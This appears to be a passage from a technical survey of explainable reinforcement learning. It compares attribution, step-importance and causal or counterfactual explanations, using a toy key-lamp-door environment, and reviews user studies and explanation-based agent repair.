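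Too little variation can make the independence rule miss even the most important cause. In the first version of the environment with the key, the key and the lamp always agree, so once either is known, the other adds no information about the reward. The rule therefore draws no arrow to the reward from either one. Broken lamps alone do not solve the problem, because the trained agent never pushes the door in the dark. If the agent also pushes at random now and then, some pushes will happen in the dark, and these will succeed only with the key. The rule can then draw an arrow to the reward from the key and none from the lamp. Yu and colleagues similarly added noise to the policy when they recorded the Lunar Lander data.

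Even when these assumptions hold, a causal graph may not describe how the agent's network makes its decisions. Zhang and colleagues call their graphs "causal surrogates" of the policy's behaviour, and say that they do not aim to recover its internal reasoning or neural computations. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "causal" for relations within the agent's neural model. It looks for a few distinct factors in the state that are enough to account for an action or for one part of the reward.

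da Costa Cunha and colleagues use "structural causal model" for a neural network $f$ that predicts the next state from the present state and action. They score feature $i$ by the average size of a gradient, $\mathbb{E}\,\lvert \partial f / \partial s_i \rvert$. Across similar states, these scores had 96% less variance than the baseline's in Cart Pole and 68% less in Lunar Lander, an average of 82%. But the baseline is random attribution, which is unstable by design, and a method that gave every feature the same score in every state would have no variance at all. The result is no evidence that causal explanations are more stable than SHAP or saliency maps.

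These scores also measure the environment's dynamics rather than the policy, which does not appear in the formula. In the first version of the environment with the key, the lamp-reading and key-reading agents would produce the same recordings and therefore get the same scores.

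## Asking what would have happened otherwise

In the second version of the environment with the key, the lamp and the door, the lamp may be broken. Suppose in one episode the agent takes the key, sees no light, stands still and earns nothing. A causal graph can show that a push opens the door whenever the agent holds the key. But it is a counterfactual question whether a push would have earned the reward in this episode, so the answer must also fit everything else that happened in it.

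*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses a driver's questions to illustrate the difference between interventions and counterfactuals. A driver who wonders whether braking hard will avoid an accident is asking about an intervention. Once the car has braked and no accident has happened, the driver can only ask a counterfactual question about whether braking hard prevented one.

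### Inferring the chance events

Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard procedure for answering such a question with a structural causal model:

1. Abduction: use the record of the episode to infer the values of the exogenous variables, which stand for chance.
2. Action: replace the equation of the variable in question with the alternative value.
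3. Prediction: recompute the other variables, keeping the inferred chance events.

The model of the environment sets $L = KW$ for the lamp, $D = L$ for the push and $G = KD$ for the return, where $K$ is 1 if the agent holds the key and $W$ is 1 if the lamp works. In the first stage, the values $K = 1$ and $L = 0$ from this episode imply that $W = 0$. The second stage replaces $D = L$ with $D = 1$. The third stage keeps $K = 1$ and $W = 0$. The lamp stays dark, but the return is now $G = 1 \times 1 = 1$, so a push would have earned the reward.

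The first stage requires a model in which lamps can fail. In a model of the first version of the environment, $W$ is always 1 and a held key always lights the lamp, so no values of the variables reproduce the episode and the calculation cannot start.

Skipping the first stage leads to a different error. Suppose that nine lamps in ten work, and that a model draws $W$ afresh whenever it simulates an alternative. It still gives the right answer about the push, because the door opens whether or not the lamp works. But it gives the wrong answer about step 2, where neither of the agent's two actions has any effect. It simulates the other action with a new lamp and predicts an average return of 0.9. Since the actual return was 0, the agent appears to have lost 0.9 by choosing an action that made no difference. With the inferred value $W = 0$, the model correctly predicts a return of 0.

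The record does not always settle what chance did. In general, the expected counterfactual return is an average over the possibilities that remain:

$$\mathbb{E}[G_{D=1} \mid e] = \sum_u G_{D=1}(u)\,P(u \mid e)$$

Here $e$ is the record of the episode, $u$ is a set of values for the exogenous variables, and $G_{D=1}(u)$ is the return that a push would earn under those values. The same formula works for other changes. Suppose researchers made the agent leave the key on the floor. The lamp then stays dark whether it works or not, so the probability that it works is still 0.9. If the agent had taken the key, its expected return would have been 0.9.

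Abduction requires the distribution of the exogenous variables, and the later stages require the equations. As Deng and colleagues point out, researchers often have neither, and some counterfactuals cannot be determined even from unlimited data. Suppose an agent can push one of two doors, and each door opens half the time. In one model, a single coin toss opens both doors or neither. In another, the toss opens exactly one of them. Experiments that allow only one push per episode cannot distinguish these models. But if a push on the left door fails, the right door would also have stayed shut under the first model and would have opened under the second.

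In a simulator, researchers can often avoid the problem by saving the complete state and the random seed, then replaying the episode with one change. They cannot do this with a recording of a real robot or a real road.

Methods called "counterfactual" often skip at least one of the three stages. Deng and colleagues mention a well-known algorithm by Foerster and colleagues (2018) that estimates how much each agent in a team contributes to the result. It has "counterfactual" in its name, but it and several successors skip abduction. Deng and colleagues also note that "counterfactual explanation" usually means any explanation based on changing a model's input, which need not involve causality in the environment. Such methods can still be useful, but most of them describe the policy or the average episode, not what would have happened in a particular episode.

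### States that would change the action

Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, begin with the usual meaning of the term in supervised learning, where a model assigns labels to inputs. Someone whose loan application a model has rejected may want to know the smallest change that would get it accepted. For an agent in state $s$, the equivalent is the most similar state in which it would choose some other action $a'$:

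$$\min_{s'} \; d(s,s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(s') = a'$$

The distance $d$ is usually defined to be smaller when fewer features change. For agents that play Atari games, Olson and colleagues (2021) trained a generative network to produce images of similar states in which the agent would act differently, so that people can compare them with real frames.

In the first version of the environment with the key, the lamp-reading agent pushes the door at step 3. The most similar state in which it would stand still is one with the key and a dark lamp. For an agent that reads the key instead, it is one with a lit lamp and no key. These answers correctly describe the two policies, but neither state can occur. If the method considers only states that can occur, it has to change both features, and both agents get the same explanation. Shapley values had the same problem, because the two agents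 behave differently only in impossible states.

Gajcin and Dusparic argue that supervised learning's definition of a counterfactual explanation does not carry over directly, because an agent acts in sequence and has goals and plans. An agent at step 3 cannot go back and pick up a key, whereas a rejected applicant can follow the explanation's advice and apply again. Two states may also have nearly identical features even though one cannot be reached from the other. For example, moving a pawn back one square barely changes a chess position, but no legal sequence of moves can do it.

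Goals matter because an agent may act differently in the same surroundings when its task changes. A taxi agent may turn left only because its next task is to drop off a passenger. Changing the task would then explain the turn better than moving a nearby car.

A change to the state can also affect the agent's later actions. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning: Quantifying State and Temporal Importance* (Wang et al., 2022) uses a causal model to measure how much a feature affects the agent's actions at the same step and at later ones. In the first version of the environment, removing the key from the agent's hand at step 2 darkens the lamp and so prevents the push at step 3. The key at step 2 therefore affects the action at step 3, even though the policy never reads the key.

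### Responsibility for a choice

Testing features by changing one at a time can miss causes when either one is enough to produce the action. For example, an agent might push the door if it holds the key or the lamp is lit. When both are true, changing either one alone doesn't stop the push, so the test finds no cause for it.

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, use a definition of cause that handles this case. For a policy that reads a list of features, a set of features $X$ is a cause of the chosen action if there is another set $W$, called the witness set, for which two things are true:

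- the agent still chooses the same action when some or all of the features in $W$ take certain new values and $X$ stays as it was;
- the agent chooses a different action when $X$ changes as well.

The witness set may be empty. The responsibility of the cause is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + |W|}$$

where $|W|$ is the number of features in the witness set. For the agent that needs either the key or the lamp, the lamp is a cause with the key as its witness. Without the key, the agent still pushes as long as the lamp is lit, and stands still once the lamp goes dark. The lamp's responsibility is therefore 1/2, and so is the key's. For the lamp-reading agent, the lamp needs no witness and has a responsibility of 1, while the key is not a cause.

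The MeanRESP algorithm, which Nashed and colleagues introduce, averages over many witness sets and many alternative values. Let $\beta$ be the size of the witness set, with every size equally likely. Let $\phi(w)$ be 1 if the agent keeps its action when the witness features take the values $w$, and 0 otherwise. Let $\phi(w,x')$ be the same when $X$ also takes the value $x'$. The expected score is

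$$\rho(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\phi(w)}{1+\beta}\,\big(\phi(w) - \phi(w,x')\big)\right]$$

Without the fraction, the score is the Shapley value of a single feature, with missing features drawn independently. The fraction lowers the score when many other features have to change first. It also excludes cases where the witness features alone change the action.

For a state with the key and a lit lamp, with each feature drawn as present half the time, the two kinds of score are as follows:

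| The agent pushes if | Shapley value (key, lamp) | Expected responsibility (key, lamp) |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is lit | 0, 0.5 | 0, 0.375 |
| It has the key or the lamp is lit | 0.125, 0.125 | 0.0625, 0.0625 |
| The key and the lamp are both present or both absent | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.3125, 0.3125 |

Nashed and colleagues state that a feature's Shapley value is never below its responsibility, but the last row is a counterexample. Their proof assumes that the difference in brackets is never negative. It is negative when changing the witness alone stops the push and changing $X$ as well restores it. These cases lower the Shapley value but don't affect the responsibility score.

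For large problems, MeanRESP samples witness sets and values instead of trying them all. The sampled version never reports a cause that fails the definition, because a score can rise above zero only when a sample satisfies the definition. It can miss causes, especially those with low responsibility.

Unlike Shapley values, MeanRESP also scores groups of features. If the agent plans with an explicit model of its environment, the method can also treat rewards and transition probabilities as possible causes. Nashed and colleagues demonstrate this on a small map with four goals and a robot that may break down. At one junction, the robot turned left. When each repair earned a reward of −1, the rewards of two goals were causes of this choice, with scores of 0.30 and 0.55. When each repair earned 2, the first goal's reward was no longer a cause. The explanation thus revealed a badly designed reward,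 under which the robot would never go to that goal because it could earn more by repairing itself again and again.

For an agent controlled by a neural network, only questions about the state are practical, because the network has no separate reward or transition variables to change. Nashed and colleagues also stress that their method explains why an agent chose an action, not why an action with random effects led to a particular outcome. In the episode with the broken lamp, it would identify the dark lamp as the cause of the agent standing still, but it could not determine whether a push would have earned the reward.

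### Two courses of action side by side

Other methods change the action and show the consequences. COViz, developed by Amitai, Septon and Amir, visually compares the outcome of an agent's chosen action with that of an alternative.

*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) proposes SPOT (Sampling Policy Observation Tree), which builds a tree of possible futures in a simulator. At the current state, SPOT draws $N$ actions from the agent's policy and counts how often each one appears. It simulates each distinct action once to find the next state, then repeats the process from that state, down to a fixed depth. The main path follows the most frequent action at every level. The alternative path starts with the second most frequent action, then follows the most frequent action at each later level.

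SPOT compares the two paths on rewards, estimated values, queues and other quantities, and combines the evidence into a recommendation to trust the agent, watch it or intervene. Gozlan and Goldman tried it on an agent that controls the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. The agent picks one of four light phases every 5 seconds. Ten minutes into the simulation, a stationary vehicle blocked a lane beyond the sensors' range, so the agent's input looked normal while a queue grew there.

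Two decisions after the blockage began, SPOT recommended intervening and suggested a different phase. SHAP scores for the same decision showed which inputs the agent had used but not the decision's consequences. At a later step, while the lane was still blocked, SPOT recommended trusting the agent.

The example shows what looking ahead can add, but it is weak evidence that SPOT detects hidden disruptions. The first recommendation came only 10 seconds into the blockage, and Gozlan and Goldman do not compare it with the same step on a clear road. The tree also extended only three decisions ahead, or 15 seconds, and it could include the hidden queue's effects only because the simulator contained the blocking vehicle. At a real junction, someone would first have to infer the queue from other evidence, which is the abduction stage again.

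Gozlan and Goldman call the second path counterfactual, but SPOT simulates forward from the present without inferring any chance events. Under Bareinboim and colleagues' distinction, this answers a question about an intervention, which is the right question for an operator who still has to decide what to do. However, SPOT simulates each action only once, so one path may look better than the other by luck.

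SPOT can also overlook a good alternative to which the policy assigns a low probability. With $N = 100$, as in the experiment, an action with a probability of 0.01 is never sampled in about 37% of cases. Gozlan and Goldman prove that, with enough samples, the most frequent action in the tree is the one with the highest probability under the policy. This is reassuring but not very informative, because SPOT already has access to the policy's probabilities. The proof does not cover the accuracy of the simulated consequences.

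A method by Tsirtsis and colleagues (2021), as Deng and colleagues describe it, analyzes a completed episode instead. It uses a causal model to search for the best sequence of actions that differs from the actual one in a given number of places. In the episode with the broken lamp, if only one action could be changed, the method would change the push at step 3. Limiting the number of changes keeps the alternative close to what the agent did, so the result identifies particular mistakes rather than a completely different way of playing.

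### Small random changes to every action

Comparing single alternatives does not show what generally makes a policy succeed or fail. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, study this by adding a small random shift to each of the agent's actions over many episodes. They then summarise the effects in a causal model with only two variables, a cause $Z$ and the return $Y$:

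$$Y = \alpha Z + \text{noise}$$

The method learns two functions. One, $\tau$, turns the states and actions of an episode into a value of $Z$. The other, $\omega$, turns the shifts into a single intervention on $Z$. Training aims at interventional consistency, which means that the small model should respond to interventions as the full system does. If $P^{(i)}$ is the distribution of episodes under the shifts $i$, the requirement is

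$$\tau\big(P^{(i)}\big) = P_{\text{small}}^{(\omega(i))}$$

The left side shifts the actions in the full system and then summarises the episodes. The right side makes the corresponding change directly in the small model.

Suppose an episode has two actions that do not affect each other, and the return is $3a_1 + a_2$ plus noise. Then $Z = 3a_1 + a_2$ is a consistent summary. Shifting the first action by 0.1 raises $Z$ by 0.3, and the return rises by 0.3 in both the full system and the small model. If $Z$ were $3a_1$ alone, shifting the second action would change the return in the full system but not in the small model.

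Kekić and colleagues keep $\tau$ readable by building it from separate scores for each variable, value and time. This gives a heat map for each variable, with time on one axis and the variable's value on the other. It shows, for example, that a certain arm angle late in the episode is associated with a high return.

Kekić and colleagues prove that if an exactly consistent summary exists, it is the only one, apart from the scale and zero point of $Z$. The proof assumes that the noise is additive and meets a technical condition, and that $Z$ has some effect on the return. Without such a result, two equally good summaries could explain the same policy in conflicting ways. The method found the exact solution in ten artificial systems built to have one, but a real control task is not guaranteed to have one. The proof also relies on shifts to all the variables that $\tau$ summarises, including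 the states, whereas the experiments with agents shift only the actions. The proof therefore supports using the approach on those agents, but does not guarantee that a particular heat map is correct.

In one of those experiments, the agent has to swing a pendulum upright with a motor too weak to lift it directly. For one policy, the heat maps associated high returns with pendulums that started at the bottom right and swung clockwise, and low returns with those that started at the bottom left and swung anticlockwise. The average rewards from the two starting areas confirmed the difference. The task is symmetrical, so the bias must come from the policy.

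For a second policy, the map of interventions indicated that more negative torque would raise the return, especially late in the episode. In the recorded episodes, the policy often let the upright pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then swung it through a full turn to recover. More negative torque at the top would have stopped it from tipping.

The other experiment used a simulated table tennis robot arm driven by artificial muscles. Cumulative reward tended to be high when the arm swung back beforehand and forward as the ball arrived, and low when it swung forward too early. Balls towards the outer edge of the table and balls that bounced close to the net were harder to return. Kekić and colleagues checked this against 400 balls that the robot had missed. More had passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than the inner side.

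The causal evidence is weaker for the findings about the balls than for those about torque, because it comes from natural variation between launches rather than from experimental changes to the balls' paths. The missed balls support these findings, but a direct test would launch otherwise identical balls at different parts of the table.

### Random actions as interventions

StateMask, which replaces some of an agent's actions with random ones, also intervenes. For a single step, the causal effect it relies on is

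$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid s_t] - \mathbb{E}[G \mid s_t, \mathrm{do}(A_t = \text{random})]$$

The first term is the expected return when the agent acts normally in state $s_t$, and the second is the expected return after a random action. Since a random number generator picks the action, no confounder can influence both that action and the return. A mask network can therefore support a causal claim without a causal graph. It most directly tests a claim about the masked steps as a group, that replacing all their actions with random ones barely changes the expected return.

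EDGE and the Deep State Identifier do not have this advantage, because they learn only from recorded episodes.

The meaning of the effect depends on the kind of random action. Kekić and colleagues' shifts keep each action close to the agent's own choice, so they show how the policy could do slightly better or worse. StateMask makes larger changes, which show where the policy is fragile.

Both approaches estimate average effects, which can differ from what was true in a particular episode. Suppose again that nine lamps in ten work, so that the lamp-reading agent earns 0.9 on average. Replacing one of its actions with the opposite one changes the return as follows:

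| Action replaced | Average change over all episodes | Change in the episode with the broken lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the key at step 1 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Either action at step 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Pushing or standing still at step 3 | −0.8 | +1 |

On average, taking the key is the most important action. In the episode with the broken lamp, taking the key made no difference, because the agent would have earned nothing without it either. The action at step 3 usually earns the reward, but in this episode it lost the reward.

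A mask network can partly reflect this, because it reads the state. At step 3, it can score a dark lamp differently from a lit one. At step 1, the lamp is dark whether or not it works, so the network must give the same score in every episode. Only a method that uses later steps to infer that the lamp was broken can find that taking the key did not matter in that episode.

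## Using explanations to understand and predict an agent

People who study an agent without changing it usually want to predict its next action, find out whether it relies on a wrong cue, choose the better of two agents, or explain a failure. In the environment with the key, the lamp and the door, they might predict what the lamp-reading agent will do in the dark, or discover that it ignores the key. They might have to choose between this agent and the key-reading one for the version where lamps can break. After an episode with a broken lamp, they might ask why an agent that held the key stood still.

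A fidelity score cannot show whether an explanation helps people understand or predict an agent, because people can misread a faithful explanation or fail to see how it applies. Researchers have to test that with user studies, but a survey by Milani and colleagues found them in only 16 of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning (cited in Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025, *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*).

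### Predicting the next action

The best evidence on prediction comes from Madumal and colleagues, who tested their causal explanations on 120 people recruited through a crowdsourcing site. They split the participants evenly into four groups. One group watched an agent play StarCraft II without any explanation. A second group was also told which variables an action was likely to increase. The other two groups received explanations from the causal graph, either short or more detailed.

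The participants who received explanations watched 15-second clips and could ask why the agent had taken one action or not taken another. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1, and a wrong prediction earned 0.

| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.53 |
| Variables that the action increases | 8.97 |
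| Causal graph, detailed version | 10.20 |
| Causal graph, short version | 10.90 |

People given the short causal explanations scored significantly higher than both baseline groups, but people given the detailed ones did not score significantly higher than either. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the group without explanations had learned little from watching. When Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know", the averages hardly changed. With this scoring, people given the short causal explanations got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right, and people without explanations got about 4.2.

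An improvement of just over one question in eight is modest but useful. Participants could answer half of the questions only by combining explanations from different clips. They did only slightly worse on these than on the others, which suggests they had learned something about the agent's strategy and were not just recalling what they had seen.

However, the causal graph describes what actions achieve in the game, so it should help most with agents that play sensibly. A reader who knows that pushing opens the door for anyone with the key would wrongly expect the lamp-reading agent to push in the dark. The experiment also had no group that saw saliency maps or Shapley values, so it cannot show that causal explanations are better than attribution.

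Zhang and colleagues compared local causal graphs with SHAP values in a study of eight experienced strategy-game players. The players predicted what would happen a few steps after a given state in MicroRTS. In one condition they saw the local causal graph for that state, and in the other they saw SHAP values and could look back through earlier states. Each player took part in both conditions, with different questions in each. All eight answers given with the causal graph were correct, compared with four of the eight given with SHAP values.

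Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory and say the study was too small for a proper statistical comparison. Each condition had eight answers, presumably one from each player, so the result depends on four players who were right with the graph and wrong without it. If the two conditions were equally good, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all four differences favoured the graph.

The questions may also have favoured the graph. One asked which of the agent's unit types would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. A player could almost read the answer from the graph's arrows. SHAP values measure how much each input contributed to the agent's action, so they help little in answering that question.

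Other studies of prediction compare explanations of the same general kind. In *RACCER* (2023), participants studied ten states of an agent, along with counterfactual states in which it would have acted differently, and then predicted the agent's actions with 76.19% accuracy. The study compared these counterfactual states with ones from another method, so it does not show whether either kind is better than no counterfactuals at all.

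Explaining less can also make prediction harder. *(when) Are Contrastive Explanations Of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* compares complete explanations of a policy with contrastive ones, which describe only how the policy differs from another. The complete explanations were generally more effective when they were the same size as the contrastive ones or smaller, and no worse when they were larger. This is a reason to be cautious about "why not?" explanations, which are popular because people often explain things by contrast. A reader who doesn't already have a clear picture of the alternative has to work out both the alternative and how the policy differs from it.

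In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw a map of a search-and-rescue mission with four agents and four tasks, and judged which tasks would happen under which conditions. They answered better with the paper's explanations than with a baseline method's. The paper attributes the improvement to showing people both the conditions that certainly apply and those that might.

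*ReShap* describes an easier test, in which 50 participants were shown a decision tree and had to work out which action it would select in states from Ms. Pac-Man. This measures how well people can read the tree. If the tree is a surrogate for another agent, someone could read it perfectly and still predict that agent badly, because the tree may not imitate the agent well.

### Finding a wrong cue

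Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people notice that an agent relies on a wrong cue. They added pixels at the top of each Atari frame to reveal the most probable action of an expert agent. They trained another agent to predict the expert's policy, so that it would learn to use these hints. Thirty-one students compared this agent with a control agent by watching saliency videos. Greydanus and colleagues report that the videos helped the students reason about the agents, and that non-experts could use them to detect an agent that was succeeding for the wrong reasons.

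Saliency maps should do well at this kind of task. A saliency map can reveal the hint pixels' influence at once by highlighting a corner of the screen that has nothing to do with the game. Someone watching the agent play would miss this influence, because an agent that copies an expert looks skilful.

Most wrong cues are less obvious than planted pixels, because they are part of the game or correlated with something that is. For example, the score displayed in Amidar looks like a wrong cue, but Atrey and colleagues found that saliency maps gave almost no information about how the agent used it. The students' success with planted pixels therefore supports using saliency maps to find suspicious inputs, which someone must then test by changing them.

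Counterfactual states should also help with this task. For the lamp-reading agent, the nearest state in which it acts differently has a dark lamp and an unchanged key, which indicates that the lamp is the cue. Causal graphs of the environment are less promising because many omit how the policy uses its inputs. A list of critical steps would show when a wrong cue did the most damage, but not what the cue was.

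### Recognising a goal and choosing between agents

To choose between two agents, a person has to know what each has learned to pursue. Towers and colleagues tested whether explanations convey this. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different reward. One was rewarded for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts they make vulnerable, and a third for every step it survived. The fourth lost points for every step it survived, so it learned to die quickly.

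The study had 100 participants. In each question, they saw a game state with an explanation of one agent's decision and picked the agent's goal from the four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each participant answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. After the four questions on each kind, they rated how well it had helped them understand the agent's goal, on a scale from 1 to 5.

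| Explanation | Correct goals | Average rating for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Video of what the agent did after a similar observation in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map from SARFA | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Only the video let participants identify every goal reliably more often than by guessing. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die, which participants identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so participants needed to look only at the sign.

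With SARFA's saliency maps, participants' most common answer was wrong for every goal. For example, they most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life wanted to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people assume the network attends to what they would attend to if they had the same goal. A viewer who assumes this will misread even a perfectly faithful map.

The comparison is not quite fair to SARFA, which explains a single action and is not meant to reveal a long-term goal. Towers also helped to develop the other three methods. A more serious gap is that no group watched the agents play without an explanation. The best explanation was a video of an agent's behaviour, so its advantage may come from showing what the agent does over time, which an ordinary recording also shows.

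Septon and colleagues (2023) tested the choice between agents more directly. According to Towers and colleagues, Septon's team trained agents on reward functions ranging from sensible to irrational and asked people to pick the better of two. Their explanations combined a summary of the agent's behaviour with a breakdown of its expected return by source of reward. Combining explanations is appealing because each provides information the other lacks. A summary of selected clips shows what an agent does in many situations but not which information it uses, so some researchers have added saliency maps, which show this for a single moment.

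Huber and colleagues (2023) trained Ms. Pac-Man agents that valued the game's rewards differently. They showed people counterfactual images for an agent and asked which two sources of reward it valued most. Towers and colleagues, who also discuss this work, conclude that people did poorly in all three studies but felt confident. So there is little evidence yet that any of these explanations helps people choose between agents, except by showing them more of what the agents do.

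### Accounting for a failure

To show how an agent could have avoided a failure, *ACTER* (2024) generates counterfactuals, which are alternative sequences of actions that would have changed the outcome of an episode. Its user study compared them with explanations that identified the actions responsible for the outcome but offered no alternatives. People without expertise were no better at diagnosing and correcting failures with the counterfactuals, although they rated them higher on every measure of quality.

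The comparison explanations already identified the important actions, so the result suggests that adding an alternative did not help people further, not that counterfactuals are useless for this task. *ACTER* notes that earlier studies of counterfactuals had shown people one state at a time, whereas its own participants had to connect several states and actions with a later outcome. Someone can see that another sequence would have worked without understanding why.

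There is little evidence that identifying the critical steps helps people, though it is the obvious way to start explaining a failure. In *StateMask*, Cheng and colleagues showed 41 participants videos of the penalty shoot-out game Kick-And-Defend, with the critical steps highlighted according to StateMask, EDGE, the lazy gap or Value-max. The participants chose the explanation that best matched their intuition. StateMask received 71% of the votes when the agent was nearly optimal and 59% when it was not.

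Those are clear majorities with four methods to choose from, but they do not show that StateMask is better at helping people understand the policy, as Cheng and colleagues conclude. They did not ask participants why the agent had lost or what it should have done instead. Matching intuition is also a poor test of explanations for the failures that most need explaining. Nobody would have suspected the decisive step in those failures, so a faithful explanation should look wrong at first.

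Saliency maps and Shapley values can help explain the decisive step once someone has found it. At the last step of the episode with the broken lamp, a Shapley value would show that the agent stood still because the lamp was dark. None of these studies tests whether people can combine the two kinds of explanation this way.

### Liking, trusting and predicting

Many user studies measure only what people think of an explanation. Zuo and colleagues asked participants to judge, yes or no, whether a saliency map was reasonable and fitted their own understanding. This question is similar to StateMask's question about intuition and has the same weakness.

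Nashed and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, two experiments with roughly 200 people each. Both used short clips of a simulated self-driving car on a motorway. In the first, participants saw three clips and ranked seven explanations of the car's behaviour by how well they would help someone understand it. Four came from the MeanRESP method, which identifies causes among the features of the state, the rewards, the transition probabilities or the values of possible future states. The other three came from older methods that do not calculate causes.

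People preferred the causal explanation to the older one that used the same type of information, whether that was features, rewards or transition probabilities. The type of information also mattered, since an older method based on features of the state ranked above the causal explanations based on rewards or transition probabilities.

The preference is statistically very strong, but it may partly be a preference for fuller explanations. In one example, the older method's explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal explanation added that a collision in the left lane was two seconds away and that the right lane was empty. Most people would prefer the second explanation even without knowing which method produced it. Every explanation also used the word "because", even when its method had not established a cause.

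In the second experiment, Nashed and colleagues told half the participants that they were passengers and the other half that they could take over the driving. Participants then rated how much each explanation increased their trust and understanding, and whether it had been necessary. The two groups differed significantly only in how they rated explanations based on the values of future states. Ratings of trust and understanding had a correlation of 0.68, but an explanation that increased understanding did not always increase trust by as much. Neither experiment tested prediction, and Nashed and colleagues acknowledge that asking people how much they trust a system is a weak way to measure trust.

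People's opinions of an explanation can differ greatly from how well they perform with it, as studies that measure both show. In Towers and colleagues' study, participants rated the sentence describing the next action almost as high for understanding as the video (3.50 against 3.56), although they identified the goal far less often with it. The expected rewards ranked second for accuracy but last for rated understanding. When participants felt very confident, they were right 60.3% of the time with the video but only 20.8% of the time with the sentence, which is worse than guessing. Someone relying on the sentence in practice would have no way to tell that they had the goal wrong.

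In Madumal and colleagues' experiment, people with the short causal explanations predicted the agent better than people without explanations, but did not rate their own understanding significantly higher. They did find the explanations more sufficient. The groups did not differ significantly on any of four measures of trust: whether they found the agent predictable, reliable and safe, and whether they had confidence in it.

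Pierson, in *The Impact of Different Summaries as Reinforcement Learning Explanations on Human Performance*, likewise found that some explanations led to more correct answers about agents and their strategies, but that people's trust in their assessments did not directly correlate with their performance. The research also appeared as *Comparing explanations in RL* (Pierson, Arendt and colleagues, 2024). In the search-and-rescue study, people both answered better with the new explanations and rated them higher, but ratings and performance do not always agree, so high ratings cannot replace a test of performance.

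More trust is not always a good result. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their explanations may have failed to increase trust because the agent was not a trustworthy StarCraft II player. If so, the explanations worked as they should. An explanation that made people trust the lamp-reading agent more would be harmful in a place where lamps often break, even if people liked the explanation. A better measure is whether people rely on an agent when it is about to act well and step in when it is not.

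### The evidence for each task

The studies test some tasks more than others. If no study has directly tested an explanation on a task, the case for using it depends on whether it contains the information the task requires.

| Task | Attribution | Step importance | Causal or counterfactual explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | Did worse than causal graphs with eight experts | No direct test; a weak argument | Better than no explanation with 120 people |
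| Find a wrong cue | Helped 31 students find a planted cue | No direct test; a weak argument | Plausible for counterfactual states |
| Choose the better agent | No better than guessing at recognising goals | Plausible for selecting clips to watch | Poor results with counterfactual images |
| Account for a failure | Plausible once the decisive step is known | Plausible, but tested only against intuition | No better than naming the responsible actions |

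None of these studies compares all three kinds of explanation on the same task. Even when a study compares two, the explanations often differ in other ways too. In Zhang and colleagues' study, players could look back through earlier states only when they had SHAP values. Towers and colleagues compared a video, a graph of rewards, a sentence and an image. A difference in the results may therefore come from the format or the amount of information.

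A fairer comparison could use the environment with the key. Four groups would watch the same recordings of the lamp-reading agent. One would get no explanation, and the other three would get equally short ones. The first of these three would learn that the lamp has a Shapley value of 0.5 and the key has 0. The second would learn that steps 1 and 3 are important and step 2 is not. The third would see a causal graph with arrows from the key to the lamp, from the lamp to the push, and from the key and the push to the reward.

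The Shapley values and the causal graph would both point to the right answer if the researchers asked what the agent would do with the key and a dark lamp. But the third group would probably get it wrong if the researchers left the arrow from the lamp to the push out of the graph, as graphs of the environment alone do. The second group would already have the answer if asked which actions the agent had to get right. Only the complete causal graph would fully explain why the agent earned nothing in an episode with a broken lamp, although people might still fail to find the explanation there.

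## Using explanations to repair and improve an agent

A person can think about an explanation and decide what to change, but a training procedure needs something it can act on directly, such as a state to start from, an action to avoid or a reward to adjust. Most examples of training with explanations use step importance, because an important step has a position in a recorded episode, and a program can reset a simulator to that step and let the agent try again. A highlighted patch of pixels doesn't give a program a comparable starting point.

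Restarting at a chosen step gives an agent more practice in situations it rarely meets. Suppose again that one lamp in ten is broken in the second version of the environment with the key, the lamp and the door. In 1,000 ordinary episodes, the lamp-reading agent holds the key in the dark about 100 times. If half of the episodes started from that situation, it would do so about 550 times. But the agent stands still in the dark and earns nothing, so the extra practice helps only if the repair procedure also has it sometimes try other actions, such as pushing the door.

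### A table of corrected actions

Guo and colleagues repair an agent without retraining its network. They collect episodes that the agent lost and use EDGE to find five important consecutive steps in each. They replay each episode ten times, with random actions at those steps. Whenever a replay ends in a win, they store the states and the random actions in a table. In later games, the agent takes the stored action if the current state almost exactly matches one in the table, and follows its policy otherwise.

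In an episode with a broken lamp, some of the replays would include a push at step 3 and earn the reward. The table would then contain the right action for an agent holding the key in the dark.

Over 500 games, the table raised the agent's win rate by 2.75 percentage points in Pong, 2.91 in You-Shall-Not-Pass and 1.21 in Kick-And-Defend. Guo and colleagues also built tables from steps chosen by four other explanation methods. Three of these tables lowered the win rate in Pong, one of them by 3.66 points. The choice of steps therefore matters. But they did not compare these tables with one built from randomly chosen steps, so the results do not show how much of EDGE's gain comes from the explanation.

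The table may store a random action that preceded a win without causing it. It also cannot help in a state that differs more than slightly from the stored ones. Guo and colleagues expect close matches because the same agent's games start in similar states and follow the same policy.

### Restarting training from critical steps

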